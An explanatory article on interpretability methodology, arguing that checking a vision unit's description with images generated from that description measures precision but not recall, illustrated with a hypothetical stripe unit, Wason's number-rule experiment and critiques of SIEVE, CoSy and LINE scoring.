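# Circular evidence when images made from a description are used to test what a vision unit responds to

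## Units, their descriptions and the images made to test them

Vision models are neural networks that process images, and each contains thousands of small parts, called units, that respond strongly to some images and weakly to the rest. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, try to describe what a given unit responds to, such as dog faces or brick walls. To check a description, many of them now give it to an image generator and measure how the unit responds to the resulting images. This check takes little effort and exposes many bad descriptions, but it is circular because the description being tested determines which images are used.

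### Units and when they fire

A unit is any part of a vision model that gives one number per image, called its activation. The units in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) include single neurons, channels (banks of neurons that apply one filter at every position in the image), directions in a layer's activation space, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break a layer's activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

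Many units in a vision model give a value for every position in the image, so testing a unit means choosing how to combine these values into one number. The image encoder of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, has 4,096 positions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean over all positions, as *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) did before it. A mean favours large things, so a strong response to one striped cuff in the corner of a photograph can average out lower than a faint response to stripes across a whole wall.

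A unit "fires" when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, which researchers usually set from the unit's own activations on a probe set, a fixed collection of images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold so that the unit fires on the top 1% of the probe set. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses positions inside images instead of whole images, and sets the threshold at the top 0.5% of those positions. Because both thresholds are relative, even a unit with no preference worth describing will fire on some of the probe set. Ji and colleagues guard against this by keeping only units whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. They have no such guard against a probe set that lacks the relevant images, and they acknowledge that limited coverage can bias a description.

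### From top images to a description

Researchers rank the images in a probe set by how strongly they activate a unit and look only at the top few. Ferrando and colleagues use five, and Ji and colleagues use twenty. With a top-1% threshold, a unit fires on 500 images in a probe set of 50,000 photographs, so a description based on twenty leaves 480 unexamined. Kopf and colleagues warn that the top images show only the extreme tail of a unit's behaviour.

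A description is a claim in ordinary language about which images make the unit fire. Mu and Andreas match units against a fixed set of labelled concepts, which they combine with "and", "or" and "not". Ji and colleagues crop each top image to the region where the unit responds most, sort the crops into clusters, and give each cluster the two best-matching phrases from a prepared list. In the standard method, which Ferrando and colleagues set out to improve, researchers show the top images to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) and ask it to explain them.

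*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer procedure to describe its units, which are "digital twins", networks that predict the activity of individual neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. The researchers screen 1.2 million photographs for each unit. One model captions the top fifteen in detail, and a language model then condenses the captions into a single hypothesis.

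Describing a unit's top images in words loses information. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a written description of a unit and two new photographs, and had it pick the photograph with the higher activation. On datasets of birds and cars, it was right 59 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better in every setting when they gave it the top images instead of the description. The pairs were deliberately hard, similar overall but far apart in activation, so the low scores do not mean the descriptions are worthless. They suggest that a description is a rough summary of images that were already a narrow sample.

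### From a description to new images

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. It starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. It fills in whatever the prompt leaves open based on the pictures it was trained on, so a prompt for a camel will probably give a picture with sand in it. An image editor takes an existing picture and a written instruction, such as "replace the zebra with a horse", and makes that change while leaving the rest mostly the same. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave both tools to a language model that designs its own experiments. The editor is for testing whether a unit needs a particular feature to fire.

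With a generator to hand, the usual sequence goes like this:

1. Record the unit's activation on every image in the probe set and pull out the top images.
2. Write a description of what those images have in common.
3. Turn the description into one or more prompts.
4. Generate images from the prompts.
5. Measure the unit on the generated images and compare the result with its activations on ordinary photographs.
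6. If the unit responds strongly enough, declare the description supported.

Ji and colleagues' method proposes descriptions of a neuron, then tests them with images generated from those descriptions. For one neuron in ResNet-18, a small and much-studied image classifier, it proposed "Small Round Beards" and "Curly Dense Coat", both based on the images that activated the neuron most. Both descriptions would have looked reasonable without the generated images. But the neuron fired on only 26% of the images generated from the beard description, compared with 98% of those from the coat description, so they rejected the first and kept the second.

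Lad and colleagues follow the same steps and call the outcome a "closed-loop validation". In V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, 96.1% of 205 units responded to generated images above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural photographs. This figure uses only the best generated image for each unit, after a search over small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, so one good image per unit is enough. With random photographs put through the same search, only 8.8% of units passed the threshold, so the content of the descriptions clearly matters.

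The evidence becomes circular at step 3, where the description becomes the prompt. Until then the evidence comes from the probe set, which nobody assembled with this description in mind, but from step 3 on every test image is made from the description. Ji and colleagues consider it an advantage that the generated images are "primarily determined by the hypothesized concept", since this keeps the peculiarities of the probe set out of the test. They are right that the images are a new test, and a description that happened to fit twenty photographs can fail on them, as happened with the beards. But if the description leaves out something the unit responds to, the images will leave it out too. Each image is meant as a positive test, meaning that it fits the description and the unit should therefore fire on it. No step in the sequence checks whether the unit also fires on something else.

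One V4 unit shows the effect on a small scale. It responds to round, glossy, eye-like shapes against backgrounds of various colours. The description correctly identified the eye-like shape, but the generated images did not fully reflect that the unit responds regardless of background colour. The images still drove the unit strongly.

### The stripe unit

All the procedures below use the same example, a hypothetical stripe unit. By stipulation, it fires on stripes on any surface, whether hide, cloth or painted metal, and on nothing else. Its probe set contains many wildlife photographs and few other images of striped things, so its top images are mostly zebras. Given these images, a language model describes the unit as "zebras".

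A unit that responds to stripes might be wrongly described as responding to "zebras". If the generator is then given the prompt "a photo of a zebra" and makes fifty images, all fifty zebras have stripes and the unit fires on every one. The description gets a perfect score even though it is wrong. The test includes no striped deckchairs, because nothing in the word "zebras" would lead anyone to generate them.

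Two rival descriptions, meaning others that account for the same observations so far, are "stripes" and "black-and-white animals". On zebras all three agree. Elsewhere they part company:

| Image | Unit fires? | Fits "zebras"? | Fits "black-and-white animals"? | Fits "stripes"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tiger | yes | no | no | yes |
| Striped deckchair | yes | no | no | yes |
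| Panda | no | no | yes | no |
| Brown horse | no | no | no | no |

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) includes a real unit similar to the stripe unit, captioned "Baseball—or stripes?" The paper compares photographs that activate units of GoogLeNet, an early image classifier, with images built up from noise by adjusting the pixels until the unit responded. It argues that photographs mix the causes of a response with things that merely accompany those causes.

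### Four ways a description can be wrong

Precision and recall help to tell the mistakes apart. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that make the unit fire. Recall is the share of images making the unit fire that fit the description. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary "pets" neuron and pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The description "dog" has perfect precision, but its recall is only two thirds because it leaves out the cat. With "animal", recall is perfect but precision drops to a half, since the neuron fires on only three of the six animals.

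"Zebras" is too narrow a description of the stripe unit, just as "dog" is too narrow for the pets neuron. Every zebra image makes the unit fire, but so do images of tigers and deckchairs. These are counterexamples, images that do not fit the description but make the unit fire. Mu and Andreas found a real case in a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. Under the older method of picking one label per unit, unit 106 was labelled a "bullring" detector. Using longer formulas, they showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. They scored each formula by its overlap with the unit, which is the share of positions where the concept was present and the unit fired, out of all positions where at least one of these was true. The score rose from 0.05 for "bullring" to 0.17 for a formula of ten concepts, so even the better description accounts for only a small part of what the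 unit does.

A description can also be too broad. If the stripe unit is described as a detector of "patterned surfaces", the description covers all stripes, but it also covers polka dots and checks, which don't activate the unit. A generator can produce these counterexamples from the description itself, provided it doesn't draw stripes every time. Mu and Andreas describe a water detector for which their best short formula was "water or river, and not blue", so "water" alone would have been too broad.

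The description "black-and-white animals" is wrong for a different reason. Zebras are black-and-white animals, but these properties only co-occur with the real cause and don't make the unit fire. The description therefore wrongly predicts that the unit will fire for a panda and not for a tiger.

Ferrando and colleagues found this mistake in many top-image descriptions. For comparison, they fed the model a blank white image, added a unit's direction to the encoder's internal activity, and had the attached language model describe the result. They scored descriptions from both methods by overlap with the regions where the unit was active, then took the 300 units whose two scores differed most. In both models they studied, more than 40% of these units had a background description under the blank-image method and an animal description under the top-image method. For example, the top-image method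 described a unit for dense, tangled branches with berries as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The percentage doesn't estimate how common this is among all units, because they picked the 300 for disagreement. When they hid every part of the top images where the unit was inactive, the share fell to between 6 and 8%.

Hiding the surroundings works when the feature that activates a unit and the feature that appears with it are in different parts of the image, but a zebra's stripes and colouring occupy the same pixels. Gu and colleagues found this problem in closely related categories, such as bird species, where two units can be active on nearly the same images and regions even though one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. Texture and colour get entangled in the same way. A map of where the unit responds supports both descriptions in such a pair equally.

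A unit may also respond to several things when its description names only one. If the stripe unit also fired on bicycle wheels, "stripes" would be true but incomplete, and a test on generated stripes would never reveal the response to wheels. The description would have high precision and low recall, just like one that is too narrow, but replacing it with a more general concept would not fix it. It would need a second clause. Olah and colleagues showed a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

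That count depends on the words available. One of their units matched "cradle or autobus or fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the inventory lacked that concept, so the label reads like a list of three unrelated causes. They counted 28 units of this kind among the 88 they judged meaningful. If the inventory had lacked a word for stripes, the stripe unit would have been labelled "zebra or tiger or deckchair", and a reader could easily have counted it in the 31%.

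## What a passed test on generated images shows

The percentage reported for a passed test is the share of images fitting the description that make the neuron fire. Ji and colleagues describe the 98% activation rate for "Curly Dense Coat" as "confirming the correctness of the concept". But the test doesn't measure how many of the images that make the neuron fire show curly, dense coats, and that share could be small.

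### Precision without recall

Let D be the set of images that fit a description and U the set that make the unit fire. Precision is then P(U | D), the probability of U given D, and recall is P(D | U). A generator prompted with the description is meant to produce images from D. If it does, the share of those images that make the unit fire estimates P(U | D). The test then includes no images from outside D, so the result would be the same whether the unit fires on nothing else or on many other things.

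In an invented pool of 10,000 images, 1,000 show stripes, and 100 of those show zebras. Real units miss some images, so the stripe unit in this example fires on 93% of striped images, including 93% of those with zebras, and on no others. It therefore fires on 930 images, 93 of which show zebras. The description "zebras" has a precision of 93%, because the unit fires on 93 of the 100 zebra images, and a recall of 10%, because 93 of the 930 images it fires on show zebras. "Stripes" has the same precision, 930 out of 1,000, and a recall of 100%. A tester who generates images from each description should find that the unit fires on about 93% of them in both cases.

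Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

P(D | U) = P(U | D) × P(D) / P(U)

For "zebras" in this pool, that is 0.93 × 0.01 / 0.093 = 0.10. The generated images supply only the first factor. The tester can read P(U) off the probe set, but someone has to count the zebras in it to get P(D). Recall also depends on the pool. If 900 of the 1,000 striped images showed zebras, as they might in a collection of wildlife photographs, "zebras" would have a recall of 90% and would look like a nearly complete description, although the unit had not changed.

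According to *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to describe neurons over several rounds, the CoSy test assumes that if a label accurately explains a neuron, the neuron should activate more on images generated from the label than on random photographs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) makes the same assumption about good labels. Both papers state the premise correctly, but it doesn't justify concluding that a label is accurate because the neuron responds strongly to the generated images, as the "zebras" example shows.

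A wrong label can still pass when many labels are compared at once. The SemanticLens score takes a neuron's mean activation on each label's images and scales it so that the lowest mean in the list scores 0 and the highest scores 1. If a neuron responds to stripes, and zebras have bolder stripes than most striped things, "zebras" will score higher than "stripes".

Oikarinen and colleagues devised a test for this problem. They made a correct description too narrow by deleting its label from a random half of the images it applied to, then checked whether a given score dropped. They wanted a drop for more than 90% of neurons. Averaged over vision and language models, precision dropped for only 46%, about what chance would give. For idealised neurons that matched their concept perfectly, it never dropped. The overlap score that Mu and Andreas used dropped for 94% of real neurons and for all the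 idealised ones. Overlap also separates the two descriptions in the invented pool, at about 10% for "zebras" and 93% for "stripes".

Tests on generated images can't simply switch to overlap, because measuring overlap requires knowing which of the other images fit the description. Researchers usually count every image that did not come from the prompt as not fitting, even though the ordinary photographs may well include some zebras. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this encourages researchers to use scores that missing labels don't affect, and those scores favour descriptions that are too specific.

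### Wason's number rule

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, studied the same problem in a well-known psychology experiment. He gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fit a simple rule. To discover it, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and was told whether the set fit. Students were asked to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but most students thought of something narrower, such as numbers going up in twos. Because every set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, a student could keep testing such sets and hear "yes" each time.

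One nineteen-year-old tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and all three sets conformed to the rule. She announced that the rule was a progression of twos, because the numbers "can hardly have any other connection". She gave up after proposing two more wrong rules and spending 45 minutes on the task.

Six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. For each student, Wason counted the sets that clashed with the student's stated reasons and the sets that agreed with them. The ratio of clashing to agreeing sets averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. The six also tried more sets before announcing, 8.0 on average against 3.68. The students chose their own strategies, so these figures alone don't prove that strategy made the difference,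 but the logic of the task gives a good reason to think it did. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the task to eleven language models in *Failing to Falsify* and found the same habit.

A "no" doesn't necessarily help either. The set 6, 4, 2 gets a "no", which is what a student who believes the rule is "going up in twos" would expect. Wason notes that only a set that breaks the student's rule and still gets a "yes" can eliminate a rule that is too narrow. Likewise, the stripe unit's failure to fire on a brown horse fits "zebras" as well as "stripes". Adding hundreds of ordinary photographs as controls won't distinguish the two unless some show stripes without zebras and the tester checks how the unit responded to those. If it fired on even one striped deckchair, that would be enough to rule out "zebras".

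### When a positive test can refute a description

Wason's result contributed to a general warning against "confirmation bias". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that the warning conflated testing cases where you expect a "yes" with avoiding cases that could prove you wrong. The two amount to the same thing in Wason's task, because he deliberately chose a rule broader than the ones people think of, but they can differ in other tasks.

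Klayman and Ha distinguish five ways in which a hypothesis can relate to the truth. Here they are for the stripe unit in its original, tidy form:

| Description | How it relates to the images that fire | Can an image that fits it refute it? | Can an image that does not fit it refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zebras" | lies inside them | no | yes, a striped deckchair |
| "Patterned surfaces" | surrounds them | yes, polka dots | no |
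| "Black-and-white animals" | overlaps them | yes, a panda | yes, a tiger |
| "Clear blue skies" | has nothing in common with them | yes, any clear blue sky | yes, any zebra |
| "Stripes" | coincides with them | no | no |

A test on generated images can therefore refute a description that is too broad, or one that names something that merely accompanies the real cause. The 26% that Ji and colleagues found for "Small Round Beards" is a refutation of this kind. But the test cannot refute a description whose only fault is that it is too narrow, however many images the tester generates.

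Klayman and Ha also show that positive tests are often the more efficient choice. Suppose a description covers about the same share of all images, p, as the unit fires on. If the description is wrong, the chance that an image outside it will expose the error is roughly p/(1 − p) times the chance that an image inside it will. For a unit with a top-1% threshold, that factor is 1/99. Stray firings are therefore hard to find among random photographs, while a generator can produce fifty positive tests on request.

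The argument for relying on positive tests assumes that the description covers about as many images as the unit fires on. In the invented pool, "zebras" covers 1% of the images, but the unit fires on 9.3%. A description written from the top twenty of 500 firing images can easily be too narrow in the same way, and then the argument no longer holds.

Positive tests can reveal more if the tester also describes what silences the unit. Klayman and Ha recount a 1980 experiment in which Tweney and colleagues relabelled Wason's answers, so that every set of numbers was either "DAX" (in increasing order) or "MED" (anything else). People treated these as two rules, ran positive tests on each, and did much better. Lad and colleagues did something similar with neurons. Besides the images meant to activate each unit, they generated images from a description of what suppresses it, and these drove 97.6%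 of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural photographs. But DAX and MED together cover every possible set of numbers, whereas a pair of activating and suppressing descriptions can leave out most images. If "zebras" excited the stripe unit and "blank walls" silenced it, both descriptions would pass without anyone having tested other striped objects, such as deckchairs.

### What ten zebras are worth

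When a unit is noisy, its response to a single image is rarely conclusive. Klayman and Ha accept that successes then count as evidence too, though they are logically ambiguous. The strength of a result as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one description divided by its probability under a rival.

Suppose a zebra image makes the unit fire with probability 0.95 if "zebras" is the right description and 0.93 if "stripes" is. If the unit fires for one zebra image, that favours "zebras" by 0.95/0.93, or about 1.02 to 1. If it fires for ten in a row, and the results are independent, that favours "zebras" by about 1.24 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two descriptions equally likely would now be about 55% sure of "zebras".

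Then the tester tries an image of a striped shirt. The unit should fire on it with probability 0.05 if "zebras" is the right description and 0.93 if "stripes" is. If the unit fires, that favours "stripes" by 18.6 to 1. Cancelling that result would take 138 zebra images on which the unit fires.

If the description "zebras" had nothing to do with the unit, the unit would fire on each of the ten zebra images about as often as on a random image, which is 9.3% of the time in the invented pool. Ten firings in a row therefore favour "zebras" over an unrelated description by more than ten billion to one. A high pass rate is excellent evidence that the description has something to do with the unit, which is what a comparison with random photographs establishes, but it is poor evidence for that description over a close rival.

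Klayman and Ha give an everyday example of the same mistake. People who want to find out whether someone is an extrovert tend to ask what she would do to liven up a party. This feels like a test, but introverts and extroverts give similar answers, so it can't tell them apart. Klayman and Ha call the fault "the mistaking of nondiagnostic questions for diagnostic ones". Asking about extrovert behaviour would be fine if introverts answered differently. Similarly, images generated from a description can test it if rival descriptions predict different responses from the unit, which is the reason for choosing images on which the descriptions disagree.

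A likelihood ratio needs a specific rival hypothesis, and a tester who has only thought of zebras doesn't have one. Wason's advice works without one. The tester takes an example that conformed to the hidden rule, changes it so that it no longer fits their own hypothesis, and checks whether it still conforms. For the stripe unit, the tester could use an image of a sofa with a zebra's stripes. A prompt that contains only the description will not produce that image.

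### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made a broader case against claims that no result could overturn. They argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and that pictures made this worse, because a striking image makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it represents the network faithfully. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) had found that many saliency methods gave nearly the same map after the researchers reset all the network's parameters. The maps tended to follow edges, which people find meaningful, so they looked right regardless of what the network was doing.

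A similar problem affects single units. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random static. A method that searches for the neuron's ideal input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that excite it most.

To show what a better claim would look like, they give four versions of one hypothesis. The first, that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function, is too vague to be proved wrong. The second, that such neurons exist, could be proved wrong but would explain little if true. The third predicts that disabling these neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The fourth predicts how the drop in accuracy will vary with a neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, and a result that would favour the rival.

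Claims about the stripe unit can improve in the same way. "The unit represents zebras" is as vague as "foundation". "Some zebra images make the unit fire" is testable but very unlikely to fail. "The unit fires on at least 90% of zebra images and on fewer than 1% of other images" can fail on either count, and it fails in the invented pool because the unit fires on 8.5% of the images without zebras. A stronger claim would add that if the unit responds to stripes instead, it will fire on a striped shirt but not on a zebra with its stripes edited out.

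An activation rate like the one Ji and colleagues report answers the complaint about missing numbers, and a description can fail the test. On its own, though, the rate tests only the part of the claim about zebra images, not the part about other images, and it doesn't compare the description with a rival. Leavitt and Morcos also want hypotheses about what units do for the network, and they cite their own finding that networks largely don't need units selective for particular classes. What a unit does for the network is a separate question from whether its description is accurate, because a description could have perfect precision and recall for a unit that the network hardly uses.

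### How the description gets into the result

Leavitt and Morcos ask researchers to distinguish the method's effect on a result from the effect of the system under study. This is difficult with generated images because the description being tested can influence the result in four ways.

The test images are all made from the description, so the test measures the description's precision but not its recall. A better generator would not help, since for a description such as "zebras" it would only produce more accurate images of zebras.

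The generated images may also reflect the same assumptions as the description. Ji and colleagues use CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches a picture, to propose descriptions, and a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion to draw them. They acknowledge that the generator's training data may influence the images. Suppose a generator draws a zebra nearly every time someone asks for a black-and-white animal. The description "black-and-white animals" would then pass for a unit that responds to zebras but not to pandas. In that case the test can't even refute a wrong description, which Klayman and Ha say positive tests can do. If the model that wrote the description was trained on similar pictures, it may have made the same association, and the two models' agreement would be weak evidence that the description is right.

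A third kind of dependence arises when the same score is used both to select descriptions and to report how good they are. Ji and colleagues use the activation rate to remove mismatched descriptions, and it is also their main result, at 86.29% on one layer of a ResNet-50 classifier, against 57.91% for the best earlier method. The earlier methods had no such removal step, so some of the gap may come from the removal itself. Luck can also widen the gap. If ten descriptions each make a unit fire half the time, and each is tested on ten images, the best of them will make the unit fire on seven or more images about 85% of the time. Reporting only that score would overstate how well the description works. Oikarinen and colleagues ask that evaluation data be separate from the data used to write a description. The same precaution makes sense here, with the reported score coming from new images generated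 after the selection. This would remove the effect of luck, but the description "zebras" would still score 93%.

Whoever reads the results may expect the description to be true. Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting images by eye can serve as "a Rorschach test for a researcher". If a zebra image doesn't activate the unit, a tester may decide that the generator drew it badly and drop it, without looking as hard for flaws in the zebra images that do activate it. Klayman and Ha treat this problem as separate from the choice of tests, and good tests don't prevent it. Three of Wason's students who were told that their rule was wrong restated it in other words before trying any new sets of numbers. A tester can do the same by changing "zebras" to "zebra-like things" after an image of a deckchair activates the unit.

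## Running and scoring the generated-image test

Running a test on generated images involves deciding how to word the prompts, how many images to make, what to compare them with and how to turn the activations into a score. Some of these decisions can add a second kind of circularity, besides the one that comes from making the images from the description.

### Prompts and numbers of images

CoSy (Concept Synthesis) is a procedure for scoring descriptions on generated images. When Kopf and colleagues developed it in 2024, they compared five ways of turning a description into a prompt. With each wording, they generated 50 images for each of 50 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used CLIP to measure how similar the images were to real photographs of the same class. With SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" had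 the highest average similarity, 0.72. "A painting of [concept]" had the lowest, 0.64, and the other three scored 0.70 or 0.71. For Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the best wording was "photo of [concept]".

The exact wording of the prompt therefore seems to matter little for realism, as long as it asks for a photograph, but it has more effect on variety. Images from the close-up wording had an average similarity to each other of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for "photo of". Fifty close-ups of zebras may amount to a few pictures repeated many times, in which case the test covers only a small part of what "zebras" means. *LINE* varies the camera angle and lighting from prompt to prompt for this reason.

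CoSy uses fifty images per description, and LINE uses five at each step of its search. If a unit would fire on 60% of a very large number of images made from a description, a test on ten images will usually give a result between 30% and 90%, and a test on fifty between 46% and 74%. Ten images are enough to tell a description that scores 26% from one that scores 98%, but even fifty can't reliably separate 60% from 70%.

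Making more images reduces only the random error in the estimate. The tester learns more precisely how often the unit fires on one generator's images of zebras, but that rate may differ from the rate for images of zebras in general.

### Controls, thresholds and scores

CoSy compares the generated images with control images, which are ordinary photographs from the validation set of the data that the network was trained on. Let a stand for the unit's activation on a control image and b for its activation on a generated image, with n control images and m generated ones. CoSy has two scores:

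AUC = (number of pairs in which a < b) / (n × m)

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image, so guessing would give 0.5. MAD, the mean activation difference, is how far the mean activation for generated images is above the mean for controls, in standard deviations.

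Ji and colleagues call their method SIEVE, from "Select, Hypothesize, Verify", and score each description by its activation rate:

AR = (number of generated images with activation above T) / (number of generated images)

T is the threshold that the unit exceeds on the top 1% of the probe set.

Suppose three control images give activations of 1, 2 and 3, two generated images give 2.5 and 5, and T is 4. The generated image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.83. The mean activation is 3.75 for the generated images and 2 for the controls, and the controls' standard deviation is 1, so MAD is 1.75. One of the two generated images exceeds T, so the activation rate is 50%. If the stronger image had given 50 instead of 5, AUC and the activation rate would be the same, but MAD would be 24.25. A single extreme activation can therefore greatly raise MAD. The activation rate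 ignores how far an activation is from T, so it treats 3.9 like 0.1. AUC often reaches its maximum, according to *LINE*, and then it can't rank good descriptions.

An activation rate is also hard to interpret without its threshold. Only 1% of ordinary photographs in the probe set exceed T, so even a rate of 50% is far above chance. In Lad and colleagues' work on monkey neurons, 99.5% of V4 neurons passed the test when the threshold was the 90th percentile of responses to natural photographs, 96.1% when it was the 95th, and 84.4% when it was the 99th.

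Control photographs differ from the generated images both in what they show and in being real. A unit might therefore respond to something about generated images in general, such as their smoothness. Kopf and colleagues found some evidence against this by testing output units, each of which stands for one ImageNet class, so they knew the right description in advance. Images generated from the right class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks. Images generated from randomly chosen class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49, so being generated did not raise the score by itself. Units responded slightly more to generated images of their class than to real photographs of it, but the difference was small compared with the spread. For other units, a tester can rule the problem out by generating the controls too, from unrelated descriptions.

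This check compares correct descriptions only with random ones, not with close alternatives. *LINE* points out that neither AUC nor MAD passes all of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks.

### How SIEVE reaches 86%

SIEVE computes an activation rate for every description and takes the mean. It then discards every description whose rate is below that mean and takes the mean of the rest. Ji and colleagues report this second mean, 86.29%, for the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. CLIP-Dissect, the earlier method that reached 57.91%, uses CLIP to find the phrase that best matches a unit's activations across the probe set.

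Without the verification step, SIEVE's mean was 72.87%, so verification accounts for 13.4 points of the 28.4-point lead, or nearly half. Some increase is guaranteed, because removing below-average members from any group raises its average.

Ji and colleagues don't say whether they filtered the earlier methods' descriptions in the same way. If they didn't, they compared only SIEVE's better descriptions with all of CLIP-Dissect's. If, for example, half of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions had an activation rate of 90% and the other half 26%, the mean would be 58%, and SIEVE's filter would raise it to 90%. The fairer comparison is between SIEVE's 72.87% and CLIP-Dissect's 57.91%, both without SIEVE's filter. Even this may favor SIEVE, because SIEVE also leaves out units that have no clear preference, and Ji and colleagues don't say whether CLIP-Dissect's mean leaves out the same units.

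Another drawback of using the mean as the cut-off is that whether a description passes depends on the other descriptions in the layer. "Small Round Beards", with a rate of 26%, would pass in a layer with a mean of 20%. In the ResNet-50 layer, a description with a rate of 70% would fail, although the unit fires on its images seventy times as often as on ordinary photographs. A cut-off fixed in advance would give each description the same result in any layer.

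The final layer can be checked without generated images. Each unit there stands for a class, so researchers can measure how similar its description is to the class name. With the same list of 3,000 common words, SIEVE scored 0.7914 and CLIP-Dissect 0.7868. With a shorter list, CLIP-Dissect was ahead, at 0.7942 against 0.7848. The two methods therefore nearly tie in the layer where the right answers are known. This doesn't contradict SIEVE's large lead in activation rates, which comes from the layer before. SIEVE could still be better at describing units in that layer, but nobody knows the right answers there.

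The final layer also provides the best evidence that verification works. Verification raised SIEVE's similarity to the class names from 0.7656 to 0.7914, and this measure doesn't depend on the generator. The test images are also new, and the test does reject descriptions, as it did with the beards. Using the activation rate to throw out bad descriptions is reasonable. The problem is using the same measurements again to report how good the remaining ones are.

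### Using the same score twice

Suppose that every description in a collection has a true activation rate of exactly 60%, so none is better than another. The tester generates ten images from each and keeps the descriptions for which the unit fires on six or more. By luck, some descriptions do better than others:

| Images that make the unit fire, out of 10 | Share of all descriptions | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
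| 5 or fewer | 36.7% | no |
| 6 | 25.1% | yes |
| 7 | 21.5% | yes |
| 8 | 12.1% | yes |
| 9 | 4.0% | yes |
| 10 | 0.6% | yes |

The tester keeps 63.3% of the descriptions, and their average score is 69.5%. The extra 9.5 points come entirely from luck. With fifty images per description and a cut-off of thirty, the average would be 64.9%, so larger samples reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

Scoring the surviving descriptions on a fresh set of images would bring the average back to 60%. If they really were better than the rest, they would also score higher on the fresh images, so rescoring would not put a sound method at a disadvantage.

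Ji and colleagues don't give the number of images per description, so readers can't work out how much of SIEVE's 13.4-point rise is luck. Rates as far apart as 26% and 98% suggest that much of the rise reflects real differences. Readers still need to know how many descriptions the filter removed, because a method that kept only its single best description could report a rate near 100% while leaving almost every unit undescribed. Reports should therefore give the unfiltered mean and the share of descriptions kept alongside the filtered mean.

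A method can also gain an advantage by searching for descriptions with the same kind of score later used to evaluate them, even if the images are different. INVERT, an earlier method, picks the label with the highest AUC on labelled photographs, and Kopf and colleagues warn that this may favour it when methods are compared on CoSy's AUC. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, INVERT scored slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect on AUC (0.96 against 0.95) but lower on MAD (4.62 against 4.98).

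LINE searches for descriptions by making images with SDXL, the same generator CoSy uses to score them. To see how much this helped, *LINE* repeated the search with a different generator, FLUX, and kept SDXL for the scoring. The average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the 0.84 of the best earlier method, so the shared generator explains some of LINE's lead but not most of it.

The paper adds a score that uses no generated images. A vision-language model rates how well each ordinary photograph matches the description, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the unit's activations. It was about 0.05 for both versions of the search. A correlation this low is hard to interpret because the rating model's errors affect it, but it shows that an AUC of 0.95 doesn't imply a close match with the unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs. When the researchers joined each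 unit's three best labels into one description, the correlation rose by about half, to 0.07, while AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. One plausible reason is that the longer descriptions cover more of what activates the units, which AUC on generated images can't measure.

### What the generator adds

A prompt for a zebra also tends to produce dry savanna grass, just as a prompt for a camel tends to produce sand. Because the generator does this repeatedly, making fifty images instead of ten won't average the grass away.

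For the stripe unit this is harmless, since grass doesn't make it fire. But the top images for a unit that fires on dry grass could also be mostly zebras, and a language model could describe that unit as "zebras" too. The unit would fire on nearly all the generated zebras because of the grass behind them, and the description would pass. The unit wouldn't fire on a zebra in a stable, but the generator never draws one. In this case the test overestimates even precision, because its images represent zebras on savanna, not zebras in general. Real units can be mislabelled in this way. Ferrando and colleagues found a unit for tangled branches that the top-image method described as a bird.

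Generators also add a style. *LINE* compares three generators and finds that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tends towards photorealism, while SDXL and FLUX produce more stylised images, with FLUX's being the most cinematic. A unit that responds to dramatic lighting could fire on FLUX images of almost any subject.

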